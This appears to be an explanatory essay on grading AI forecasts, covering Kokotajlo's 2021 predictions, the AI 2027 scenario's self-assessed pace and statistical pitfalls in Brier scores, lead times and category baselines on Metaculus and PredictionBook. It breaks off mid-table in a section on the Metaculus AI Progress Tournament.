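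For Diplomacy, the actual date is the doubtful one. It comes from Cicero, Meta's program of November 2022. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview with Kokotajlo about his old post, in which he said that Cicero was "kind of cheating". He recalled that it matched good human players only while they didn't know they were facing a machine. If Cicero doesn't count, the verifier has no date for the event and can no longer use the ratio of 0.32.

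Kokotajlo also predicted a larger role for Diplomacy. In his story, developers train AI systems to play the game and then use the same methods to build the assistants of 2026. He told Collier that this was "totally wrong", because companies instead trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research. A record of his forecasts should list the Diplomacy milestone separately from the claim about training methods, so that an early success at the game isn't mistaken for evidence that he foresaw how agents would be developed.

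These are the exceptions, though, and the praise was for everything else. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) split the chapters for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and judged 19 of them (54%) totally correct. According to the yearly figures, nine more were partly right or ambiguous and seven were wrong. The row of totals lists eight and six by mistake. A reader noticed the error and proposed a grand total of 37, but the yearly figures add up to 35. The published average for correctness is 1.43 points out of 2, while the yearly figures give 1.34.

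The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The result is therefore a rough figure, and it doesn't cover the chapters for 2025 and 2026.

Another grader could easily reach a different total. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 nobody would train a model substantially bigger than those of 2023. The 2025 evaluation counts this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier told him that it didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models.

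Collier nevertheless calls the post "frighteningly accurate", which is a defensible view of its predictions about the technology. In his entry for 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about making them run longer before answering. If the release of OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024 counts as the event, his measured lead time was 37 months and his claimed lead time was 47, a ratio of 0.79. But he wrote only that running longer is "what's cool", which sets no threshold, so another verifier could pick a different date. He conceded to Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

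He also erred in the other direction, admitting in a later comment under the post that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. On a fair reading, his record is strong for a forecast made in 2021, but well short of "all right". He got about half of his separate claims fully right, often described the next technical step correctly, and was off by nearly two years or more on the two dates his admirers mention.

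The rule about starting the clock applies to one of Kokotajlo's claims. His published story stops in 2026, but in another comment he asked readers to put it on record that he had envisioned an AI takeover in 2027 when he wrote the post, and had an unfinished draft that said so. He mentions how people received ChatGPT, so he can't have written the comment before the end of November 2022. Readers may well believe him, but nobody can date a private draft, so the clock for the 2027 forecast starts at least fifteen months after the post appeared.

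### Events that have not happened yet

A lead time can be measured only after the event has happened, so an average of measured lead times leaves out pending events and can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster predicted that each of five events would happen within 12 months. Three happened, after 6, 12 and 18 months. The other two have not happened after 24 months. As yes/no forecasts, those two failed at month 12, but their lead times can't be measured yet because the events may still happen.

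| Prediction | Claimed lead time | Measured lead time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months | 6 months | 0.5 |
| B | 12 months | 12 months | 1.0 |
| C | 12 months | 18 months | 1.5 |
| D | 12 months | At least 24 months | At least 2.0 |
| E | 12 months | At least 24 months | At least 2.0 |

The average over A, B and C is 12 months, so the forecaster could claim perfect timing. D and E have not happened after 24 months, and counting them at 24 gives an average of (6 + 12 + 18 + 24 + 24) ÷ 5 = 16.8 months. This is a minimum, and it will rise until both events have happened. If both happen at month 36, the average will be 21.6 months.

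Leaving out events that haven't happened yet makes forecasts that were too early look more accurate than they were, because the average then excludes the slowest events. The median is safer, and here it is 18 months regardless of when or whether D and E happen, because both have already taken longer than that. A verifier can state the median exactly as long as more than half of the events have happened and every remaining one has already taken longer than the median.

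That condition fails if some predictions are recent. Add a prediction F, which the forecaster published nine months ago and which hasn't come true. Counting it as nine months would pull the average down to 15.5, as if the forecaster had become more accurate by making another prediction. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who joined a trial late, and they use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case only for as long as anyone has observed it:

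- At 6 months there are six predictions under observation and one event happens, so 5/6 of the events are still to come.
- F drops out at 9 months, which leaves four.
- At 12 months one of the four happens, and the share becomes 5/6 × 3/4 = 62.5%.
- At 18 months one of the remaining three happens, and the share becomes 62.5% × 2/3 = 42%.

The share first falls below half at 18 months, so the estimated median is still 18.

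The same correction raises the average ratio for Kokotajlo's post from 0.36 to at least 0.74. The two events in the table above both came far sooner than he predicted. The table leaves out his prediction that the chip shortage would start to ease in 2024, as the industry finished many new factories. Collier reported that the factories were late and that the shortage had got worse. By January 2026, 53 months had passed since the prediction, against a claimed 35, so its ratio is at least 1.5. Three events are too few to show whether he tends to expect things too early or too late.

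### How the authors graded AI 2027

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer describes it as a story with separate numerical forecasts in its appendices. The authors didn't think every detail was likely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the story's AIs end up with. The authors had also said that the story's timeline was faster than their median forecasts.

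Most of the large events in AI 2027 are set in 2027, so almost none of the interesting lead times could be measured in February 2026. AI Futures Project therefore graded how far events had progressed along the predicted path. Its method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and, if they are, estimate their speed and stretch or shrink the rest of the trajectory to match. The grading covered events up to the end of 2025 and left out two strong new models released just before it was published.

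The pace multiplier measures speed as actual progress divided by predicted progress over the same period. A multiplier of 0.5 means progress is half as fast as predicted. One can also calculate it from dates, by dividing the time the scenario allowed for reaching some level by the time it took. It is then the reciprocal of the ratio used for lead times.

Comparing amounts and comparing dates give the same multiplier only if the predicted path is a straight line. Suppose a scenario has a time horizon doubling every four months, from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, but the real figure after a year is 4 hours. Comparing amounts gives a multiplier of (4 − 1) ÷ (8 − 1) = 0.43. Comparing dates gives 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, because the scenario reached 4 hours after eight months. Counting doublings also gives 0.67, because there were two instead of three. Dates or doublings are the better choice for anything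 that grows exponentially.

AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the multiplier, actual gain divided by predicted gain, was 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19. This result depends heavily on the starting score. Starting from the 55% used in AI Digest's survey, the multiplier would be 19.5 ÷ 30 = 0.65. That score was too old for a scenario published in April 2025, but the difference shows how unstable the calculation becomes when the predicted change is small. OpenAI also later found faulty problems in the benchmark, which made 85% slightly higher than a model could fairly be expected to score.

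The valuation multiplier comes from comparing dates. In *AI 2027*, leading companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published and reached $500 billion in October. The scenario allowed two to three months for this rise, but it took six to seven, so the multiplier is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the exact days chosen. Lifland later gave the project's figure as 44%.

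The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. If it had started at $6 billion, the multiplier would be 14 ÷ 12 = 1.17 measured in dollars and 1.10 measured in doublings. The project averaged revenue and valuation into one figure of 80%. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%. The average doesn't show that revenue was ahead of the forecast and valuation well behind it.

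The time horizon forecast received two grades, depending on which prediction was compared with METR's measurements. METR's 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the authors' forecasting model, in which AI matches the best human coders in March 2027. It rose at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had published, which was drawn incorrectly. The 0.66 should be reported first because readers saw that curve. The 1.04 is also weaker evidence because the authors chose the central run after the fact, from many that the model can produce.

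The same problem may recur at the end of 2026. For that date, the old model, run at the scenario's speed, predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The forecasters' newer model predicts about a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours. A system with a horizon of 500 hours would be far ahead of the old model's forecast and far behind the newer one's. A reader asked which of the two was the prediction, and the forecasters should answer before December.

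Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that depends partly on how it weighted its categories. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. This takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project's own revised forecast was later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

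### Objections and replies

Outsiders had checked the scenario earlier and found it closer to reality. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress "roughly one month behind", because nearly everything due in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. A reader pointed out that the scenario had appeared only that April. Being one month late on a four-month forecast means progress ran at 0.8 times the predicted pace. At that pace, events due in January 2027 would arrive in June, five months late. The predictions checked were also the easiest to verify, according to the check itself, which may be why its result is better than the authors' own.

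Another critique, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, argued that AI agents were progressing more slowly than the scenario had forecast. The AI 2027 team replied that its members' medians had already moved to between about 2028 and 2033. Those medians show the members' current opinion, but they don't affect the grade of the April 2025 forecast.

The sharpest dispute was about uplift in AI research. The blog Second Thoughts regarded this as the most important part of the forecast and noted that, by the forecasters' own estimate, it was at only 17% of what they had predicted. The blog argued that most of the 65% came from things like benchmark scores and data centres, which have little direct connection with what AI can do in practice.

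Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the figure was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. METR's randomised trial, in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without, had not yet come out. Suppose, for illustration, that they originally estimated an uplift of 1.20 for April 2025 and predicted 1.50 for the end of the year, and that they now estimate 0.98 for April and 1.25 for December.

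| Starting point | Actual change | Predicted change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Revised estimate, 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The authors graded themselves by the first method and described the result as arguably too harsh. Kokotajlo argued that the slope of the line was about right but the whole line was too high. That is a reasonable defence of the predicted rate, but not of the scenario as published, because being wrong about the present makes every later date too early. Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83, but he probably meant 17% of the predicted pace, since he called the number "so low" in the same reply.

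A larger difficulty is that nobody can look up the outcome. Lifland called the uplift figure an educated guess. Apart from the trial, the forecasters mainly cite a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median speed-up of two times for coding, and they think the figure for research as a whole is much lower. The grade therefore compares the forecasters' present guess with their past one. It belongs in the report under a separate heading, with a wide range, and is weaker evidence than either side treats it as.

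Second Thoughts accepted the explanation and added two corrections. It had also counted a wrong prediction about AI propaganda against *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo pointed out that the error he had conceded was in the 2021 post, and that *AI 2027* hardly mentions propaganda before mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project's verdict that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace drew objections too. One reader noticed that several of these predictions describe Agent-1, a fictional model that, on the project's graph, can do tasks that take a person between a week and a month. No real model came near that in 2025, so it is odd to count descriptions of Agent-1 as fulfilled. Another reader objected to the claim that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was on track. The project had based this claim on Anthropic and OpenAI raising their safety levels, but Anthropic had raised its level because it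 could not rule out the danger, which is much weaker evidence than finding that the danger existed.

Some of the qualitative hits have no lead time, so a verifier should leave them out of any count. For example, the scenario's leading company writes a document of rules for its model's behaviour and trains the model to follow it. The authors remarked that this was already true when they published, and that it was an easy prediction.

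### The estimates of 2026

By the spring, Lifland thought that valuations had caught up. The scenario had a leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026, and private trading in OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares implied slightly more than that. A reader preferred official figures, which put OpenAI at $852 billion. From a start of $300 billion, that gives a multiplier of 0.79 if growth is measured in dollars and 0.87 if it is measured in doublings, so whether valuations were "about on trend" depends on which price one accepts. The target for the end of the year is also unsettled, since the February grading lists $2.5 trillion but Lifland read it as $3 trillion when he looked at the scenario again.

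On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that it had graded the scenario again and that reality seemed to be moving about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. This estimate and the earlier one of 65% both count from April 2025, so together they give an estimate of the pace since the end of 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 contained about 5.9 months of scenario progress. At 80%, the middle of the new range, the 16.4 months to mid-August contained 13.1. The difference is 7.2 months of scenario progress in 7.4 months, almost exactly the predicted pace. Using the ends of the new range instead gives a pace since January of between 0.76 and 1.2 times the predicted one.

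This calculation assumes that the project used the same measures and weights both times, but it may not have, especially for uplift. A different starting estimate of uplift could raise the total without any change in AI. The project also gives uplift more importance than before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives it the most weight in forecasting when AI will automate coding, though it acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure.

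If 70% to 90% is right and holds, the scenario's takeoff would begin between March and October 2027 and end between April 2028 and March 2029. The AI Futures Project went further in its next revision, published on 10 November 2026, announcing in the title that the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement at the centre of the scenario, "Will Happen in 2027 After All". TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspected that many people were only catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier.

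If the "After all" title proves right, the lead time will depend on which forecast it is measured from. Suppose the explosion begins in July 2027. The lead time would be 27 months from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025, but only eight months from the November 2026 revision. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The 27-month figure leaves out this period, when they thought a later date more likely. The eight-month figure is too harsh, because they never ruled out 2027. The record should list the forecasts of April 2025, February 2026 and November 2026 separately, each with its lead time and the probability its authors gave to 2027 at the time.

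## How accuracy changes with lead time

A forecast made the day before a deadline should be more accurate than one made two years earlier, because more information is available. To check this, a verifier might group scored forecasts by lead time, the time from forecast to resolution, and compare the average Brier scores. In that comparison, accuracy can stay level or even improve as lead time increases, because people ask different questions about next month than about the next decade.

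### A reversal in an invented record

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions one month ahead and another 100 one year ahead. Some are about events with an even chance, such as a company's next model topping a certain leaderboard. Others are about events that happen 5% of the time, such as a government taking over an AI company.

| Kind of question | Brier score a month ahead | Brier score a year ahead |
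|---|---|---|
| Even chance | 0.16 (80 questions) | 0.24 (20 questions) |
| Rare event | 0.03 (20 questions) | 0.05 (80 questions) |
| All questions | 0.134 | 0.088 |

The forecaster does worse a year ahead on both kinds of question, but the overall score is about a third better because most of the long-range questions are about rare events, which are easy to score well on. Always forecasting 5% for events that happen 5% of the time, for example, gets a score of 0.0475. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

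A baseline that assigns 50% to every even-chance question and 5% to every rare event would score 0.21 on the month-ahead set and 0.088 on the year-ahead set. Relative to this baseline, the forecaster's skill score is 0.36 a month ahead and zero a year ahead.

Real data show the same pattern. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that longer-running markets had about the same raw Brier scores as shorter ones, but their early prices had less skill. A few days after opening, the price of a market due to resolve in a year contained almost no information beyond the base rate. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a March 2023 analysis of the site's record, found that on Metaculus, too, questions that stay open longer resolve "yes" somewhat less often, with a correlation of −0.13.

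### Three comparisons by niplav

The blogger niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* examines how accuracy changes with lead time, using about 48,000 data points from Metaculus and 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook, a less formal site where any user can decide whether a forecast came true. It compares all forecasts with one another, then whole questions, and finally earlier and later forecasts on the same question. In the results below, a positive correlation means that the Brier score gets worse as lead time grows.

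| Comparison | Metaculus, public data | Metaculus, full data | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Whole questions | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| Forecasts on the same question | Worse further ahead | Worse further ahead (+0.19 on average) | Worse further ahead |

On PredictionBook, forecasts made further ahead scored slightly better overall, by about 0.003 for each extra year. The effect is tiny but statistically significant because the sample is so large. It probably arises because long-running questions on PredictionBook scored better than short ones when whole questions were compared. The same comparison on Metaculus shows no clear relationship. Chance alone would often produce a correlation that large, and its sign changes when niplav uses the full data.

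Only the comparison between forecasts on the same question holds difficulty roughly constant, and on both sites it shows the expected fall in accuracy as lead time grows. niplav's estimate of the size of the effect is much less reliable. On average, the Brier score rises by 0.0025 to 0.003 for each extra day of lead time, which would put forecasts made well over a year ahead above 1, the worst possible score. Many PredictionBook questions also had only two or three forecasts, so niplav kept just the 849 questions with at least ten.

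niplav suggests that long-range questions are often about things that change slowly, such as population. Some systems really are more predictable further ahead. A double pendulum swings chaotically, so it is hard to say where it will be in a second, but in an hour it will be hanging straight down.

In the first version of the analysis, niplav sorted the forecasts into groups by lead time and correlated the group averages, which gave −0.2 for Metaculus. A reader who used the individual data points instead got +0.02 for Metaculus, while PredictionBook stayed slightly negative. Averaging removes most of the scatter and can make a weak relation look strong. With only two groups, the correlation is always 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. niplav rewrote the analysis and credited Nuño Sempere with finding a "fatal flaw".

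The same reader then adjusted for difficulty by subtracting each question's average Brier score from the scores of its forecasts. After this adjustment, forecasts made further ahead did worse on both sites, though the correlation was very small. Another reader pointed out that the public Metaculus data were successive values of the crowd's median, at most 101 per question, rather than individual forecasts. They therefore contained much less information than 48,000 separate forecasts would. niplav later obtained 228,872 individual forecasts on 916 questions from Metaculus and repeated the analysis. The middle column of the table shows the result.

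niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than saying 50%. One curve fitted to the full Metaculus data gives 638 days and another gives 111, and they fit almost equally well. For PredictionBook, the same two kinds of curve give 18 years and less than a day. (niplav's summary table swaps the two sites' figures for the second curve.) Anyone who claims that forecasts are worthless beyond a certain number of years should therefore say which curve they used.

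### Too many forecasts of "yes"

Charles Dillon analyzed a slightly larger set of PredictionBook forecasts for Rethink Priorities and found the same surprising improvement. He also calculated the Brier score the forecasters would have expected if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
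| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The two scores fall together, and the gap between them stays at 0.022 to 0.024. Almost all the improvement therefore comes from people giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100% on long-range questions, as one would expect if those questions were easier. Dillon checked whether more experienced people were answering the long-range questions and found no difference large enough to matter. On his 798 Metaculus questions, the crowd's score worsened slightly, from 0.151 under a year to between 0.167 and 0.169 for longer periods.

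Dillon's main finding was that events happened less often than forecasters expected, and that this bias grew with lead time. He fitted a straight-line correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts. Under that correction, a forecast of 70% should have been 64% when the question resolved within a year, 53% at one to three years and 49% at more than five. The corrections aren't reliable enough to apply mechanically. They turn a 10% forecast made more than five years ahead into −2%, and they didn't produce very good calibration beyond a year when he tried them on the other half of the data.

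This bias towards "yes" differs from ordinary overconfidence, which means making forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. Someone who says 30% for events that happen 15% of the time expects too many of them, but would score better with a forecast closer to 0%. A verifier who looks only at an overconfidence score can therefore miss the bias completely. On PredictionBook, that score improved slightly with lead time while the bias got worse.

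Dillon suspects that forecasters neglect base rates. Most questions are about whether a particular event will happen, and people are reluctant to give a plausible-sounding event less than 10% when it has years to occur. Forecasts of 50% were, if anything, rarer on the long-range questions, which counts against another explanation he considered, that forecasters default to 50% when they have no idea.

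Part of the growth may come from how he measured lead time. He counted from the forecast to the resolution, and questions about whether something will happen by a certain date usually resolve early only when the answer is "yes". Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within two years. Fifty of them happen, spread evenly over the two years.

| Question resolved after | Came true | Did not | Share of "yes" |
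|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 to 2 years | 25 | 50 | 33% |

Every forecast was right on average, but this forecaster seems far too cautious on questions that resolved quickly and far too ready to say "yes" on the slower ones. Grouping forecasts by the time from forecast to deadline avoids this illusion. The illusion can't explain Dillon's whole result, because his forecasters expected too many "yes" outcomes overall, but it could explain some of the increase with lead time.

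The bias also may not hold for AI. Dillon's data cover every subject that users of the two sites asked about, and Todd found that AI experts had recently underestimated progress.

### AI questions on Metaculus

In the discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the author gave Brier scores from 2023 at several lead times. The community prediction is the crowd's median, and the Metaculus prediction is a version weighted by track record.

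| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction | All questions | Community prediction, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 |

By the community's scores, AI forecasts made a year ahead were slightly worse than saying 50% every time. By the weighted scores, forecasts made a year ahead were more accurate than those made a month ahead. Both one-year scores cover the same 13 questions, so a writer could use this table to argue either that nobody can forecast AI a year ahead or that good forecasters are most accurate at that distance.

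Thirteen questions are too few to support either claim. In niplav's public Metaculus data, the squared gap between a single community forecast and the outcome had a standard deviation of about 0.18. If AI questions vary by a similar amount, the average over 13 of them is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, so the community's true score a year ahead could be from 0.15 to 0.35. The table also has a row for three years ahead, with scores of 0.292 and 0.007, but it contains only one question.

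The set of questions also changes from row to row. Of the 40 questions scored at one month, 27 have no score at one year because they were not open long enough. The averages don't show whether those 27 were harder or easier than the rest.

There seems to be no newer breakdown of Metaculus's AI questions by lead time. Metaculus's review of 64 AI questions doesn't provide one, because it averages each score over the whole time the question was open. Such an average can differ greatly from a score at resolution. One reader of the March 2023 analysis asked why the post gave the community's score as 0.126 when the Metaculus website gave 0.092. The post's figure was the average over all times, while the website showed scores at resolution by default. It would therefore be badly misleading to quote 0.092 as the accuracy of a long-range forecast.

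### What old long-range forecasts can teach

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why forecasts made ten or more years ahead teach so little about accuracy at long lead times, even though they should be the best evidence on it. Four of the reasons are loose wording, missing data, unstated confidence and absent baselines. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check against the data. A 1967 forecast put the United States population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15.

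His other reasons concern the design of the studies:

- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because there was usually no plan to check their answers and no competing team answering the same questions.
- Few studies could show why one method did better than another, since they did not assign methods to forecasters at random.
- The questions and the forecasters' training often differed so much from the foundation's own that nobody could tell whether the results would carry over.

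Muehlhauser tried to avoid these problems by commissioning a new study of old forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to odd verdicts. He advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Muehlhauser thought more highly of the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts could be checked, so his "long-term" group consisted mostly of forecasts for three to five years. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, the decline was smaller than he had assumed, though people often quote Tetlock's statement as if the experts had reached chance.

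In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as if they had guessed at random when a question was about 375 days from closing. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. However, most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, so the 375-day result probably comes from a small and unusual set of questions.

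### Comparing the same questions

A report on lead time should compare accuracy on the same set of questions at different times before resolution, and give the number of questions scored at each time. If a forecaster has 60 resolved questions and 20 of them were open for at least a year, at most 20 can be scored a year before resolution.

| Lead time | All questions available | The same 20 questions |
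|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.14 (20 questions) | 0.14 |
| 6 months | 0.15 (35 questions) | 0.11 |
| 1 month | 0.14 (60 questions) | 0.06 |

On the same 20 questions, the forecaster's Brier score falls by more than half in the last year. The middle column, which uses all available questions, shows no improvement over that year only because harder questions keep being added.

*Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* used this method on a prediction market. For each subject, it first fixed a group of markets with prices going back to the earliest date being compared. This method makes the sample smaller, and the 20 questions above can't show how well the forecaster does on short-lived questions. A verifier should therefore publish both columns, with a baseline score for each.

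The method works best for questions with a fixed date, such as which model will lead a benchmark on 31 December, because they cannot resolve early. For questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, the verifier should group forecasts by the time left until the deadline and state how many of the events had already happened by each point.

Questions also need equal weight. If a verifier scores every daily forecast, a question open for 300 days counts ten times as much as one open for 30. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the company's superforecasters with the market on interest-rate decisions. It scored 1,756 daily forecasts, but they covered only 25 meetings, so it also averaged the scores within each meeting before averaging across meetings. The sample size for judging how much the result could be due to luck is closer to 25 than to 1,756.

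## Reporting accuracy by category

A forecaster's average score across all questions can suggest skill the forecaster doesn't have. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether an AI company will release a new model in a given quarter, which happens 90% of the time, and 100 about whether a government will ban a model, which happens 10% of the time. The forecaster knows only these two base rates and answers each question with the one that applies.

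| Questions | Forecaster's Brier score | Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 0.09 | Always 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Bans | 0.09 | Always 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| All 200 | 0.09 | Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Half of the 200 events happen, so forecasting the 50% base rate for every event gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.09 looks very good against that baseline, with a skill score of 0.64. The entire 0.64 comes from knowing that releases are common and bans are rare. That is useful to a reader who didn't know it, but it doesn't help anyone predict which company will release a model or which country will ban one.

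*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrates this effect in weather forecasting with two imaginary islands. Each island's temperature varies at random around its own average, one above zero and the other equally far below, and each island's forecasts are random draws from its own climate. The forecasts are scored on whether the day's temperature will be above zero. If the averages are 1.28 standard deviations from zero, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time on one island and 10% on the other, as in the table. When Hamill and Juras moved the two averages further apart, the pooled skill score kept rising, although the forecasts contained no information about the day's weather.

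Pooling also makes it harder to tell good forecasters from mediocre ones. A second forecaster who beats the base rate by 20% in each category would score 0.072. This forecaster has a skill of 0.20 when measured within each category, while the first has a skill of 0. Against the pooled baseline, their skills are 0.71 and 0.64, respectively.

The effect can be large in real records. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February rain forecasts for the contiguous United States on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 1 and a random one gets 0. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, and about 0.28 when they split it into six groups of places by how often rain was heavy enough to count and averaged the groups' scores.

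### Two ways to correct the baseline

A verifier can keep one overall skill score but calculate the baseline's score separately in each category before averaging it. Alternatively, the verifier can calculate a skill score in each category and average those. Both corrections give zero for the forecaster above, but they can disagree about a forecaster who is better at some subjects than at others. Take two categories with equal numbers of questions:

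| Category | Base rate | Forecaster's Brier score | Category baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-chance events | 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Rare events | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |

The uncorrected skill, measured against a pooled base rate of 27.5%, is 0.63. Averaging the baselines before calculating skill gives 0.50, and averaging the two categories' skills gives 0.30. The 0.50 is higher than the 0.30 because events with an even chance produce larger squared gaps, so their category counts for more. Hamill and Juras think that averaging the skills may be closer to what forecasters expect a combined score to mean. Publishing the two category scores, 0.60 and 0, is better still because readers can then choose their own weights.

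Category baselines need a reliable base rate, which is hard to get from a few questions. If the verifier uses the share of "yes" answers in the same questions, the baseline relies on outcomes that forecasters didn't know. For example, if ten independent questions each have a 90% chance of "yes", there is a 35% chance that all ten come out "yes". The baseline is then 100% for every question and scores a perfect 0, which a forecaster who correctly gave each question 90% could not match. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the base rate from separate data. For AI forecasts, that could mean similar questions from earlier years.

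The organiser can avoid the problem by changing the questions. For example, they can ask whether each benchmark score will rise over the year by more than its median past growth, instead of whether it will pass 80%. The chance of that should be roughly even for every benchmark. Hamill and Juras also suggest checking any design by first running the base-rate forecast through the whole calculation and confirming that its skill is zero.

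### Differences between Metaculus categories

Base rates and scores vary widely between categories on Metaculus. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the average outcome by category (1 for "yes", 0 for "no", and a position within the allowed range for quantities) runs from 0 to 0.67, excluding the highest and lowest 5% of categories. The average Brier score runs from 0.04 to 0.30 with the same exclusions, though the summary of the analysis gives 0.45 as the upper figure. The average category had only 27 resolved questions, so some of the extreme scores are probably due to luck.

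On Metaculus's track record page in March 2023, the crowd's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.126 for all questions and 0.237 for those labelled "artificial intelligence". Of the yes/no questions with that label, 36.5% had resolved "yes", so always forecasting 36.5% would have scored 0.232. The crowd median's skill relative to that baseline was about −0.02. The crowd forecast weighted by track record scored 0.168 in the same category, a skill of 0.28.

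The skill figure for all questions is much higher, at 0.46 (a score of 0.126 against a single base rate of 36.5%), partly because it gives credit for knowing which subjects rarely produce a "yes". The published averages don't show how much of the skill comes from this.

The AI score is also imprecise. In the same analysis, a recalculation from 33 resolved questions gave 0.230. If the squared gaps vary about as much as they do elsewhere on Metaculus, the 95% interval is roughly 0.17 to 0.29. This excludes 0.151, the comparable figure for all questions, so the crowd probably found AI questions harder. But the interval is wide enough to include both zero skill and skill above a quarter.

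Metaculus's AI score depends on which questions count as AI, so anyone quoting it should specify them. The site had more than one AI label, and its weighted forecast scored 0.149 under "AI and machine learning" and 0.168 under "artificial intelligence". When Metaculus reviewed its own record, it combined four labels, including a series called "Forecasting AI Progress", and reported a crowd score of 0.207 on 64 questions. A critic could accurately quote 0.237 instead.

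*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 analysis, grouped questions by the form of the answer, separating dates, quantities and yes/no events. Slightly fewer of the dated events had happened than the crowd expected. On quantities, the crowd showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but it was much too confident. Overall, the analysis found weak evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress, but didn't settle whether that was true of every kind of progress.

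### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, with cash prizes and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each question, the crowd gave a probability distribution for a quantity, such as the best score on an image benchmark or the number of papers published on a topic.

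For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which the actual value fell. A value at the 90th percentile means the forecast had given only a 10% chance of more progress than occurred. He reversed the scale for measures on which lower is better. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and average about 50. Across all 69 questions, a standard statistical test found no significant departure from an even spread.

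The picture changes when the questions are split by subject. Prieto's figures for the individual questions give these averages:

| Category | Questions | Average percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
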